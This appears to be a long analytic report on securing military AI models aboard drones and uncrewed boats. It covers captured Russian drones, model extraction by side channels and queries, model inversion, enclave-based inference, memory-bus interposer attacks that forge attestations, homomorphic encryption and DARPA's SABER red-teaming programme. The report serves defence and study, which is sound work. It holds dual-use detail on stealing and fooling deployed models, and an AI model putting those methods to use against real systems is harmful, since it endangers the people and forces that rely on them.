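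The most revealing find came from another Russian drone, a Molniya that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that its Jetson computer was unencrypted. Ukrainian experts could view the stored terrain images and examine the code, which they said showed what kinds of target the drone could recognise and attack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that computers from intact test drones were also unencrypted. A model file on an unencrypted drive can be copied as easily as the images, but neither account says that the investigators found or copied one.

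Even without the weights, a list of targets tells defenders what to disguise. People in Zaporizhzhia have put plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, though Tom's Hardware doesn't say whether the examination prompted this.

### What is on the computer

A vehicle that runs a model has to carry the model's weights, but the settings around the model may be just as useful to an enemy. For example, the check for disguised attack boats in Reifschneider's harbour study used a closing-rate cutoff of 10.9 knots for pleasure craft. An enemy who finds that number in a settings file can tell crews to keep their closing rate just below it.

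Maps and routes show where the vehicle has been and where its owners planned to send it. Radio keys can let an enemy read messages or impersonate the vehicle until the owners replace the keys. If the whole fleet shares one key, every other vehicle needs a new one too.

Mission logs can partly replace the weights. If a boat saves one camera picture a second along with the model's scores, after 30 days it holds 2.6 million pictures with the model's answers, which an enemy can use to train a substitute model. Without the logs, the enemy would have to collect those answers by sending ships past the boat.

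If the captured computer still works, the enemy can also use it to test attacks in private. The Plymouth group's evolutionary attack uses 25,000 evaluations, which take 42 minutes on a bench at a tenth of a second each. Running the same number of tests by showing a patrol boat 20 disguised ships a day would take more than three years.

Encrypting the drive stops simple copying only if the captor can't get the key. An uncrewed boat that restarts at sea has no one aboard to type a password, so it has to find the key by itself. If the key is on the same drive, encryption adds little. If the key is only in working memory, it disappears when the power fails, and the boat can't restart its model until someone sends the key again. Designers can also store the key in a protected part of the processor, such as an enclave. But while the model runs on an ordinary processor, the decrypted weights are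 in memory, and a captor who keeps the power on can try to read them there.

Ukraine encrypts the guidance software on its drones so that Russia can't easily copy it, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Developers train the models on government computers, where the training data stays. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* also describes the encryption as robust. But both articles rely on the same analyst, Kateryna Bondar, and neither reports an attempt to break the encryption.

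### Recovering a model without reading its file

A captor who can't read the weights directly may still be able to infer them through a side channel, a physical effect of the computation such as its power use, timing or radio emissions. Many chips draw slightly more power when they handle binary numbers with more 1s. A captor who knows the inputs can use this to test guesses about a weight. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, so the captor can predict how power use would vary over many inputs for each one. The prediction for the correct value should match the measurements best.

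Recovering the weights one at a time makes the search feasible, because ten 8-bit weights together have about 10²⁴ possible combinations. But a chip that does m multiplications at once mixes their effects. If they contribute equally and independently, the correlation between one weight's effect and total power is about 1/√m. With N recorded runs, random error in the measured correlation is about 1/√N. For the correlation to be five times the error,

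5/√N = 1/√m, so N = 25m.

If the chip does 1,000 multiplications at once, the attacker needs about 25,000 runs even with perfect instruments. Real measurements are noisier, and the attacker also has to work out when the chip uses each weight.

Designers can mask a weight w by splitting it into two random parts for each run:

w·x = a·x + (w − a)·x,

where x is the input and a is a new random number each time. In suitable arithmetic, neither part alone reveals w, so the simple comparison fails. This roughly doubles the number of multiplications, and the rest of the network needs further protection. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, cite an earlier survey that found masking too demanding for microcontrollers, the tiny processors in simple sensors. Larger onboard computers have more room for it, at the cost of speed and battery life.

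An enemy who can give the captured computer inputs and read the scores it reports can learn about the model through repeated queries, without the model file or a power meter. If the model multiplies n inputs by weights and adds the results and a constant, n + 1 queries are enough to recover all the weights and the constant. An input of all zeros gives the constant, and changing one of those zeros to 1 changes the score by that input's weight.

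A neural network is more complicated, but the same idea gives its gradient at one image. The attacker raises a single pixel value by a small amount h and calculates

gᵢ ≈ (score after the change − score before) / h.

At a tenth of a second per query, making one query for each of the 1.2 million values in a 640 by 640 picture takes 34 hours, and better methods need far fewer queries. A captor can therefore get most of what an evasion attack needs without extracting the weights from the processor. If the processor reports only the final label, the captor learns less from each query, but the boat's own control software may need the scores.

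Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 peer-reviewed works from 2019 to 2025 on models that run on phones and other devices. About a quarter of the attack papers concerned theft of intellectual property, such as copying a model, while half of the defences addressed it. Roughly a third of the attack papers concerned deceptive inputs, but the review found no papers on defending against them. Such defences exist, including those from GARD, so the gap is in work specifically about devices. Theft matters to a navy largely because it makes deception easier, whereas a company may reasonably worry most about a competitor copying its product.

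### One capture and the rest of the fleet

If every boat in a fleet runs the same model, one copy gives the enemy white-box access to all of them. The chance of losing at least one boat grows quickly with the size of the fleet. If each boat has a 2% chance of capture in a year, a fleet of 30 has a

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

chance of losing at least one, assuming that captures are independent. For 300 boats the chance is over 99%.

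Attack drones are even more exposed because armies deliberately send them into enemy territory. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) cites a Ukrainian expert's estimate that Russia was using 30 to 50 V2Us a day. If one in 20 landed without destroying its computer, Ukraine would get about two a day. The same expert said Russia was training the drone's AI while using it in attacks. Frequent new versions would make a captured model obsolete sooner, but Ukraine could keep up if it recovered two drones a day.

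The benefit of having the weights depends on how well the enemy could do without them. An attacker who has only a substitute model follows the substitute's gradient and hopes that it points in a similar direction to the real one. For a small change of size r, the real model's loss rises by about

r‖g‖ cos φ,

where ‖g‖ is the length of the real gradient and φ is the angle between the two gradients. With the real weights, φ is zero and cos φ is 1. If cos φ is 0.25, the attacker gets a quarter of the effect, and needs four times the amplitude, or 16 times the power, to make up for it. That is a difference of 12 dB.

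Published transfer attacks, in which a pattern built on one model is used against another, show a similar difference, though other factors contribute to it. In the radio fingerprinting study by Ma and colleagues, an attacker without the network's weights used 12 dB more power than one who had them and still succeeded less often. But the attacker without the weights also used one pattern for all packets and started late, so the missing weights account for only part of the gap.

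Reifschneider's patches lost most of their effect on a detector with a different architecture, but an attacker who knew only the model family did about as well as one who had the weights. These results come from small samples, but they suggest that hiding the weights gives little protection if the enemy can guess which published network the developers started from.

An enemy who captures the actual model can also test the pattern beforehand, in simulated glare and rough water, and call off the attack if it fails. Success rates don't measure this advantage over an enemy with a substitute, who finds out whether the pattern works only when a real boat arrives.

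### Recovering the training data

A captor may also want to know what the model learned from. Model inversion searches for an image that the model assigns very confidently to one class. A direct search often finds meaningless patterns, so attackers usually add a generator, a network G that turns a list of numbers z into a realistic picture. They then look for

maximise over z the model's score for class t on the picture G(z).

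With the weights, they can follow the gradient through both networks. Without them, they have to rely on repeated queries.

Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, built software to measure how much a military image classifier reveals this way. The US Military Academy sponsored the work. The software reconstructs between 10 and 100 images for each class and measures four things:

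- Quality loss is the share of reconstructed images that a separately trained classifier assigns to the right class.
- Feature loss measures how often the right class can be worked out from captions that a vision-language model, which connects pictures with text, writes for the images.
- Label loss measures how often such a model picks the right class from the images themselves.
- Model stealing loss is the accuracy of a copy, trained further on the reconstructed images, on the original model's private training data.

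The four percentages are averaged into a risk score. Below 55% counts as low risk and above 65% as high.

Shumaker and colleagues first tested classifiers trained on STL-10, a public set of pictures in ten everyday classes. In one comparison, the score depended on the network design, with 69.0% for VGG16, 64.3% for MobileNetV2 and 55.9% for ResNet50. Reconstructing more images per class didn't raise the risk. A slower attack, which trained its own generator using the target model, scored 60.7% on VGG16. It took up to 48 hours, which a captor who has copied the model file can easily spend.

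They then trained VGG16 to sort photographs into five classes: tanks, self-propelled artillery, air defence vehicles, and two types of Soviet-designed armoured troop carrier, the BMP and the BTR. It classified about 70% of test images correctly. They attacked it first with general-purpose tools, then again after tuning the generator and the vision-language models on the classifier's own training data.

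| Measure | General tools | Tuned tools |
|---|---|---|
| Quality loss | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Feature loss | 14.6% | 27.7% |
| Label loss | 25.8% | 33.2% |
| Model stealing loss | 23.3% | 26.3% |
| Average | 40.9% | 46.0% |

Both averages are in the low-risk band. The pictures may not have looked like tanks, despite the perfect quality score. The software saves only images that the target model already classifies correctly, and another classifier may respond to the same patterns even if a person sees nothing recognisable. Shumaker and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't measure what the images show.

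Guessing among five equally common classes would be right 20% of the time. If the other three measures were all at that level and quality loss was 100%, the average would be

(100 + 20 + 20 + 20) / 4 = 40%.

The first result, 40.9%, is therefore close to what the software would give if the images revealed nothing to the vision-language models and were useless for training a copy. The second result is somewhat higher, but to estimate the worst case, Shumaker and colleagues tuned the tools with training data that a real enemy wouldn't have.

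The low scores do not prove that the system is safe. Before tuning, the model that measured label loss recognised only 11% of real military vehicles in a test, so it could easily have missed a good reconstruction. Shumaker and colleagues attribute part of the difference from STL-10 to the military classifier's lower accuracy, which suggests that a more accurate classifier could leak more.

An enemy would learn very little from even a good picture of a typical tank, because they already know what tanks look like. The names of the classes may also be readable in the software, as the target types were in the Molniya. A sonar model could reveal more. If inversion produced a typical spectrogram for one class of submarine, the navy that operates those submarines might learn which of their tones the other navy had recorded, and could try to quieten the machinery that makes them. The pipeline's tests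 used only photographs, so they don't show whether inversion would work on a sonar model.

### Erasing, varying or withholding the model

Overwriting a terabyte drive at 500 megabytes a second takes over half an hour, which is too long if an enemy has already boarded. Deleting the encryption key takes a fraction of a second and makes the whole drive unreadable, provided there is no other copy of the key.

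Deciding when to delete the model is hard. A boat could react to an opened case, an unexpected lift out of the water or a long loss of contact, but friendly crews also lift boats, and links fail for ordinary reasons. If the trigger went off by mistake once in every 1,000 days at sea on average, a boat on a 200-day patrol would have an 18% chance of losing its model that way. An enemy who learned what sets off the trigger could disable boats without capturing them. A trigger that waits for stronger evidence may act too late, or never act if a crash cuts the power first.

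Erasure also destroys the records that investigators need to tell an attack from an accident. Instead of erasing its logs, the boat can encrypt them with a public key whose matching private key stays ashore. The boat can then write new entries, but neither it nor a captor can read old ones. The disadvantage is that the boat can't use its own history, for example to recognise a trawler it met last week.

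Using different models across a fleet limits what an enemy learns from one capture. If five models are spread evenly, capturing one boat gives the enemy white-box access to the model used by a fifth of the fleet. An enemy capturing boats at random would need about 11 captures on average to get all five. Using different models also helps boats that work together. If three boats each miss 20% of disguised vessels and their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same vessel only 0.8% of the time. With one shared model and similar views, that figure could be close to 20%.

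But every update would mean training, testing and approving five models, which would slow a programme like AMMO unless it had more staff and computers. Some boats would also have to run a model that isn't the best available. The benefit shrinks if all five models are trained on the same scarce data, because they will probably share some mistakes. Reifschneider's results suggest that the models should at least have different architectures, since retraining the same design may change little.

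Keeping a sensitive model ashore protects it from anyone who captures the boat, but the boat then needs a link to shore to use it. If each compressed picture takes 100 kilobytes, sending one a second uses 0.8 megabits per second, and 30 boats would use 24 megabits per second. Sending only small cut-outs of unfamiliar ships would use much less. In both cases, the boat's transmissions may reveal its position, and jamming cuts it off from the model. The Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for contact with an operator, so they couldn't have used a model running elsewhere.

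A navy could divide the work instead. The boat would carry a basic detector for avoiding collisions, trained on public pictures, while the model that identifies particular foreign submarines stays ashore. When the link fails, the boat can still steer safely but can't identify the sounds it picks up. If an enemy captures the boat, the shore station has to find out quickly and cancel the boat's access. Otherwise the captor can use the boat's keys to query the model.

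## Running a model on a computer an enemy may control

If a boat has to carry its model, the navy can encrypt the model file and let only a protected area of the processor decrypt it. This area, called an enclave or trusted execution environment, shields code and data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Cloud companies use enclaves to reassure customers who rent remote computers. A navy owns its computers, but an enemy may capture one and open the case to get at the hardware.

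Many small onboard computers use Arm processors, whose enclave technology is called TrustZone. *DeepTrustRT* (Babar and Hasan, 2024) describes how TrustZone divides the machine into a normal world, which runs an ordinary operating system such as Linux, and a secure world with its own small kernel and memory. The secure world can read the normal world's memory, but not the other way round.

### One protected inference, step by step

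Suppose a patrol boat's computer restarts at sea and needs the model that distinguishes warships from ferries. The computer begins with secure boot, in which the processor first runs a small program that the manufacturer permanently stored in the chip. This program checks the digital signature on the next program before starting it, and each program does the same for the one after it until the secure world's kernel is running. The trusted computing base at this point includes the chip, every program in the chain, and everyone who can sign new versions.

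The secure world then measures what it is about to run by calculating a hash,

m = H(code, weights).

The program that calculates the hash has to be trusted too, because a compromised one could output the approved value for any file. Like a signature, a correct hash doesn't rule out a backdoor that was already in the file when the navy approved it.

Next comes attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software and data it is running. The shore station sends a random number n, the enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys, and the processor signs

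s = Sign(m, n, e),

where e is the public half of the new pair. The shore station checks the signature and looks for m on its list of approved hashes. Including n prevents an intruder from replaying an old statement. The navy now also relies on the secrecy of the processor's attestation key, the manufacturer who vouches for that key, and the shore station itself.

If the statement is acceptable, the shore station encrypts the model's key with e and sends the result, which only the enclave can decrypt. On a boat without a link to shore, the processor can instead derive the model's key from m and a secret inside the chip, so that the same chip running the same software can always open the file. The boat can then restart its model in radio silence, but the model will also restart after an enemy captures it. If the key has to come from shore, the navy can withhold it from a missing boat, but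 a boat whose link is jammed can't restart its model.

The enclave decrypts the weights and runs the model. To keep the weights secret, the navy must trust all the code inside the enclave, usually including a large machine-learning library, and the hardware that blocks outside access to the enclave's memory. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce the amount of trusted code. Its system runs the inference code in a third environment, with more privileges than the normal world and fewer than the secure world. A small piece of trusted code, the same for every application, keeps the weights confidential and provides evidence that the right code and weights produced the result. The researchers built a prototype on a low-end Arm development board.

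An enclave is better at keeping weights secret than at making a boat behave correctly. The label goes from the enclave to the control software, which usually runs in the normal world. The enclave can sign the label so that the control software can detect any change, but an intruder who has taken over the control software can steer the boat regardless of the label. The picture usually arrives through the normal world too, and an intruder there can replace it before it reaches the enclave. TrustZone can reserve a device such as the camera for the secure world, but this adds the camera's driver to the trusted computing base.

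### Fitting 25 megabytes into 16

Neural networks need a lot of memory, but embedded enclaves have little. OP-TEE, the open-source secure-world software that Babar and Hasan used, supports 16 MB, while the image classifier VGG-16 needs 528 MB to run. Memory was also a problem in Intel's older enclaves. Truong, Gallagher and colleagues (2021), in *Memory-Efficient Deep Learning Inference in Trusted Execution Environments*, found that an unmodified network could take up to 26 times as long inside one, because the processor kept moving data in and out of protected memory and had to decrypt large tables of weights. Dividing the work into slices and compressing the weights cut the time to between 1.09 and 2 times normal.

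A 25 MB model with 20 equal layers is too large for a 16 MB enclave. If code and intermediate results take 4 MB, 12 MB remain for weights. Each layer takes 1.25 MB, so the enclave can hold nine at once and has to load the model in batches of nine, nine and two. Each batch overwrites the one before, so the enclave has to decrypt the whole model again for every new picture.

On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, Babar and Hasan measured about 20 ms to open and close a session with the enclave, so three loads take about 60 ms. If decryption runs at 250 MB a second, decrypting 25 MB takes another 100 ms. A boat that examines two pictures a second has 500 ms for each, which leaves about 340 ms for the calculation. Loading one layer at a time would take about 400 ms for sessions and 100 ms for decryption, leaving no time for the calculation.

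Compression can avoid the problem. If the weights share 256 values, the file can store an 8-bit index for each weight instead of a 32-bit number, which shrinks the 25 MB model to about 6.3 MB. Babar and Hasan cite a method that also removes unimportant connections and that reduced VGG-16 from 552 MB to 11.3 MB without significant loss of accuracy. These are storage sizes, and a running network also needs memory for intermediate results.

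### Meeting deadlines with DeepTrustRT

A vehicle's computer runs several tasks that each have to finish on time. OP-TEE doesn't interrupt a task inside the enclave, even for a more urgent one. A set of tasks can meet its deadlines only if the share of processor time it needs stays below 1:

U = Σᵢ (Cᵢ + sᵢc) / Tᵢ,

where Cᵢ is the computing time of task i, Tᵢ the interval at which it repeats, sᵢ the number of times it enters the enclave, and c the cost of each entry. In one of Babar and Hasan's examples, three networks need 290, 270 and 290 units of computing time and repeat every 700, 1,500 and 3,000 units. The calculations alone take 69% of the processor's time. Entering the enclave separately for each of the 8, 6 and 8 layers, at 20 units a time, raises this to 105%, which is impossible. With only two entries per network it is 79%.

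The DeepTrustRT scheduler reduces the number of entries by loading as many layers as fit and filling leftover space with layers from other networks. In one example, three networks of five layers each need 15 entries if the scheduler loads layers one at a time, five if it groups each network's layers, and four if it also lets networks share loads. Most of the saving here comes from grouping each network's layers.

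Babar and Hasan generated random sets of tasks based on three small networks and compared DeepTrustRT with loading one layer at a time. DeepTrustRT met the deadlines of up to three times as many sets and entered the enclave 5 to 11 times less often. An extended version of *DeepTrustRT* reports meeting the deadlines of up to five times as many sets when each task has a fixed priority. Babar and Hasan also added two object-detection networks to the 18 tasks of ArduPilot, an autopilot for drones. Two tasks missed their deadlines when layers were loaded one at a time, but none did with DeepTrustRT. The paper gives the networks' repeat interval as 5 without a unit, so it is unclear how demanding this test was.

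Even with DeepTrustRT, the enclave added 1.34 seconds to the response time of one network, 2.95 seconds to another and 6.96 seconds to the largest. At 30 knots, a boat covers 107 metres in 6.96 seconds. Loading single layers added less delay for two of the three networks (1.54 seconds instead of 2.95, and 5.62 instead of 6.96), which contradicts the paper's conclusion that grouping layers reduces the delay. The figures may be in the wrong order. Opening the session takes 18 of the 20 ms per entry, and a program could probably open it once and leave it open. That would speed up the single-layer method most and shrink DeepTrustRT's advantage.

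Babar and Hasan assume that attackers can't break into the enclave, and they leave the network's design unencrypted because such designs are usually public. Reifschneider's harbour results suggest that a navy may want to hide the design too.

### Three attacks on server enclaves

An enclave's memory is often on separate chips, so its data has to travel along wires on the circuit board. *YAVIN* (2026), a design for secure computing in memory, lists the dangers there as tapping the wires, reading memory chips after the power goes off, and altering data in transit. Server processors therefore encrypt what they send:

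c = E(k, a, d),

where d is the data, a its address in memory and k a secret key. The same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext c, so an eavesdropper can recognise a repeated value without being able to read it. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), this repetition is a major root cause of the recent attacks, and Intel's older enclaves for consumer computers resisted them because the encryption changed with every write.

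Makers gave up that protection to get more memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that the change was part of an expansion from 512 MB of encrypted memory to 1 TB. Suppose each 64-byte block needed an 8-byte counter to make its encryption change. The counters would take up 128 GB for 1 TB of memory but only 2 MB for a 16 MB enclave, so a small embedded enclave could have room for protection that the big servers lack.

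All three attacks published in 2025 use an interposer, a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot. WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the data passing through it. When a program signs a message, it looks up numbers in a table, and its secret key determines which ones. The attacker recognises the ciphertexts of the table entries and so learns a few bits of the key from each lookup. If each lookup reveals four bits, 64 lookups are enough for a 256-bit key.

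This method is poorly suited to reading a model's weights. Each 16-byte encrypted block holds sixteen 8-bit weights, which have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, too many for a dictionary of known ciphertexts. An attestation key is more useful to the attacker, who can use it to sign a valid statement that an ordinary computer is a genuine enclave running approved software. A shore station that accepts the statement will send that computer the model's key.

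WireTap extracted such keys from SGX, Intel's enclave technology, according to The Hacker News (2025). It works on servers with DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail extended the attack to the newer DDR5. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the operating system's kernel, and the attack takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

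Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that had every security update and used them to forge attestations for both SGX and TDX, which protects whole virtual machines. They also passed Nvidia's checks for protected graphics processors while running the work unprotected, and they extracted a program's signing keys from a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP, AMD's equivalent of TDX. A comparable attack from 2020, described in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* by Lee, Jung and colleagues, revealed only which memory addresses the processor used.

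Battering RAM tampers with memory traffic instead of observing it. Its interposer costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where some of its inventors work. The interposer behaves normally during start-up, passes the checks and then redirects protected addresses to memory that the attacker controls, according to its inventors, quoted in The Hacker News (2025). The attack works against both Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory. Intel acknowledges that the attack gives arbitrary access to SGX-protected memory, so an attacker could presumably read a model's weights directly.

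### The makers' reply

Intel considers these attacks outside the scope of its memory encryption's protection and notes that it said so in 2021. It didn't plan to issue a vulnerability number for WireTap or Battering RAM. For some recent Xeon processors, it recommends an integrity mode that helps against attacks that redirect addresses. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected and leaves the company's position unchanged. AMD also treats physical attacks as out of scope and plans no fix, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it can't change the encryption on existing processors with an update.

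The makers' exclusion of attacks by people with physical access is reasonable for a data centre with guards and locked doors, though KU Leuven's researchers warn that maintenance staff or a government could still get in. It is a poor fit for a patrol boat, because an enemy who captures the boat gains that access. The closest civilian parallel is probably the blockchain networks that Chuang and colleagues studied. Some let any computer with a valid attestation join from anywhere, so a participant can attack a machine at home.

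A navy can reduce the damage by approving individual processors instead of accepting any genuine one. Intel suggests that owners use certificates to identify their own machines, and some of the blockchain networks are adopting lists of approved machines. When a boat disappears, the shore station removes its processor from the list and rejects any statement signed with that processor's key. This works only if the navy notices the loss before the captor asks for a model, and it doesn't protect weights already in the boat's memory.

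Some attacks need no physical access. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research in which whoever controls the host computer infers data inside a protected virtual machine from timing and shared caches. Intel says careful programming inside the virtual machine can prevent this. A simple image classifier may leak less this way than other software because it reads the same weights in the same order whatever the picture shows.

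### Do the attacks work on a boat's computer?

A medium uncrewed vessel has room for ordinary servers. If they use the affected Intel or AMD processors, the findings apply directly, except where the vessel's secure boot also covers the operating system. The researchers could install a modified operating system on their own machines, but a captor using TEE.fail would first have to bypass secure boot to do the same.

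Smaller craft often use embedded boards with memory soldered in place, so there is no slot for an interposer. Attaching probes to such a board takes more skill, but the memory may not be encrypted. TrustZone separates the secure world's memory from the normal world's without requiring encryption. If the board doesn't encrypt memory, a captor who attaches probes can read the weights as they pass between memory and the processor.

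Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) requires memory encryption. *CCX* (2026), a system for running SGX programs on CCA, reports that CCA is designed to resist some physical attacks on memory, such as probing. By default, one key encrypts all the enclaves' memory until the next restart. The navy would also have to trust the firmware that manages the enclaves. The 2025 experiments were on servers, so they don't show whether an interposer would defeat CCA. A buyer should ask whether a chip produces the same ciphertext when the same data is written to the same address again.

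A microcontroller with all its memory on the same chip has no external memory wires to tap. It is usually far too small to run a ship detector, but it could protect a key. A captor can still try to work out the chip's secrets by measuring its power use.

### Computing without decrypting

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so the computer's owner never sees the data. A toy version uses a secret odd number p, here 101. To encrypt a bit b, which is 0 or 1, choose a multiple of p and a small even number and add them:

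c = pq + 2e + b.

The owner decrypts c by dividing it by p. An odd remainder means 1 and an even one means 0. With p = 101, q = 7 and e = 2, a 1 becomes 712. With the same p, q = 5 and e = 3, another 1 becomes 512. Someone who doesn't know p can multiply the two encrypted numbers to get 364,544. The owner divides that by 101 and gets a remainder of 35, which is odd, so the answer is 1 × 1 = 1.

The small even numbers that hide the bits also cause errors that grow. The two ciphertexts had remainders of 5 and 7, and their product has a remainder of 35. Multiplying by 712 again would give 175, which is more than 101, so the remainder becomes 74 and decrypts to the wrong answer, 0. The calculation is slow in practical schemes because they use enormous numbers to leave room for the errors, and many also refresh the ciphertexts before the errors grow too large.

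Neural networks mostly multiply and add, which suits this kind of encryption. But they also make comparisons, for example to replace negative numbers with zero, and designers have to substitute formulas that use only addition and multiplication.

In 2019 the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office funded Charles River Analytics to build a Secure Private Neural Network (Helfrich, 2019, *Secure neural network developed for Secretary of Defense*). *Development of a Secure Private Neural Network Capability*, an article in Mobility Engineering by two of the company's staff, explains how it works. Software first converts a network into a form suited to encryption and partly trains it on harmless, unencrypted data. Training then continues on encrypted data, including the sensitive data. In use, the network computes on the client's encrypted input, and only the client can fully decrypt the answer.

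The developers say that the system is computationally tractable and that graphics processors speed it up in proportion to their number of cores. They publish no timings, so these claims are hard to check.

With homomorphic encryption, the computer that does the calculation does not have to be trusted to keep the data secret, but someone still has to hold the key. A boat could carry an encrypted model, but the model's output would also be encrypted, and the boat would need the key to act on it. A captor who obtained that key could decrypt the output and, if the same key protects the weights, the model as well. The method therefore makes more sense between organisations than aboard a vessel. For example, a navy could compare a secret sonar recording with an ally's library without showing the ally the recording.

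### Which tasks could wait

Homomorphic encryption in software has typically been thousands of times slower than ordinary calculation, and often much worse. In 2021 DARPA started a programme called DPRIVE to develop specialised chips, aiming to cut the time for encrypted calculation to within about ten times the ordinary duration. The table shows how much slowdown would be acceptable for some hypothetical tasks on one computer, assuming a model normally takes a tenth of a second per input, about as long as the Plymouth group's ship detector takes without fusion.

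| Task | Time per input | Largest slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding other boats | 1 second | 10 times |
| Sorting 10,000 sonar images in six days | 52 seconds | about 520 times |
| Checking one suspicious boat near a harbour | 1 minute | 600 times |
| Matching one submarine recording with an ally's library | 1 day | 864,000 times |

There are so many sonar images to sort that each gets less time than the harbour check has. With ten computers, the sorting could tolerate a slowdown of about 5,200 times. Matching a single recording is the best candidate for slow methods, since a day's delay does little harm and both sides have something to hide. Collision avoidance would be only just feasible if DARPA's chips met their target, and the boat would still have to carry the key.

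### A protected model can still be fooled

Enclaves and homomorphic encryption both aim to reproduce the model's normal answer. If an enemy has painted a hull so that the camera receives the picture x + δ, then

decrypt(f(encrypt(x + δ))) ≈ f(x + δ),

and the right-hand side is still "fishing boat". An enclave will correctly attest that the approved model, with unaltered weights, gave this label to an attack boat. Such a record would help investigators afterwards, because it makes tampering with the model less likely as an explanation.

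The Secure Private Neural Network has a separate defence against deceptive inputs. It adds randomness to the network and switches between several versions of it. The developers give no test results for this defence either, and attackers can often average out such randomness.

Keeping the weights secret makes evasion harder, but if a captor keeps the boat's computer running, the enclave will still classify any picture it receives. Limiting the number of pictures would not delay the captor for long. A boat that classifies one picture a second on patrol needs to classify 86,400 a day, and at that rate the 25,000 evaluations in the Plymouth group's evolutionary attack take about seven hours.

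## Testing whole vehicles under attack in the SABER programme

Most of the experiments described so far tested one component, such as a camera's detector or a processor's enclave, and the researchers usually gave themselves whatever access the attack needed. DARPA set up SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) to test complete vehicles outdoors, with attackers who generally have to obtain that access themselves. SABER funds an AI red team, which is authorised to attack an AI system to find its weaknesses, whereas GARD funded defences.

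### From the laboratory to the field

DARPA argued in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that researchers who fool models in a laboratory mostly have complete control over the data and can see inside the model. An enemy may have neither advantage. The agency's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), added that most studies leave out how the attacker got the weights and how the altered input reached the model. These studies also tend to test single, fixed inputs. A drone's camera, however, sees its target as distance, angle and weather change, and its electronics process the picture before the model receives it.

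DARPA concluded that laboratory results give an upper bound on what attacks can do, and that nobody knows how close a real attack would come to it. An invented example shows how large the gap could be. Suppose an attack fools a model in 90% of laboratory trials. In the field, the attacker might have a 30% chance of learning enough to design it. The attack might then survive the weather and viewing angle half the time, and the vehicle might react badly to the model's mistake half the time. The chance of affecting the vehicle is

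0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 7%.

An enemy who has already captured an identical vehicle can skip the step that has a 30% chance of success, which raises the overall chance to about 22%. An enemy with ten unrelated attacks, each with a 7% chance, would succeed at least once about half the time.

The upper bound is therefore less certain than it sounds, because laboratory studies usually measure one kind of attack on one model. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that work on these risks had been "overly focused on the model", although an enemy could also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the training process. An enemy who misleads a drone's camera while jamming its radio also cuts off the operator who might have corrected the mistake. The real risk could be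 lower or higher than published success rates suggest.

DARPA's programme page, *SABER*, goes further and claims that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. The Plymouth group had already tried attacks on a working uncrewed vessel, and other researchers had sent radio perturbations over a physical channel. Neither group attacked a military system in realistic battle conditions, so the claim may hold in that narrower sense. DARPA supports its case with reasoning but gives no measurements of the difference between laboratory and field.

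### Combining four kinds of attack

SABER's red team can use physical objects, attacks on the model itself (which DARPA calls "adversarial AI"), computer intrusion and electronic warfare, which covers jamming and other ways of disturbing sensors with transmitted energy. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a set of slides for possible bidders, Bastian (2025) marked eight weak points in an example system's pipeline, including the scene in front of the sensors, the database of training images and the feed that carries the model's answers to the rest of the vehicle. He wrote that no earlier work had combined all four methods into complete attacks.

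Attacks have to work through the vehicle's AI components. Attackers may steal a model's weights to design a better attack, or alter the sensor data so that the vehicle steers wrongly, but they may not take over the steering directly. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) also rules out cyber attacks on the command posts of the vehicles' developers. SABER can therefore estimate the risk that comes with a vehicle's AI but not its total risk, because a vehicle could do well in the exercises and still be easy to hijack by means that don't involve its AI.

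The programme divides the work among three groups. Contractors build attack techniques, and one of them combines all their tools into a common kit. Developers who already have AI-enabled vehicles lend them for testing. A government team, which may include national laboratories and university research centres, plans the exercises and carries out the attacks. Bastian's slides describe a long-term aim of building software that uses information about a vehicle's pipeline to recommend which techniques to try.

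### What the attackers know

In its call for proposals, DARPA said attackers would get no system access in advance, such as passwords, model weights or backdoors planted in the sensors. But it later told bidders who asked for details that the red team will get some general information about each vehicle, and that the exercises will try white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. DARPA didn't define "hidden-box", but the bidder who asked had called it "no box", so it probably means the attacker can't even query the model.

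Varying the attackers' access is a better design than withholding everything, because it can show how much protection secrecy gives. If attackers who know the weights slow a vehicle by 40% and attackers who know almost nothing slow it by 35%, encrypting the weights gives little protection, but if the second figure is 5%, it gives a lot. The published transfer experiments with radios and harbour cameras could provide only weak evidence of this difference, because they changed several other things at once.

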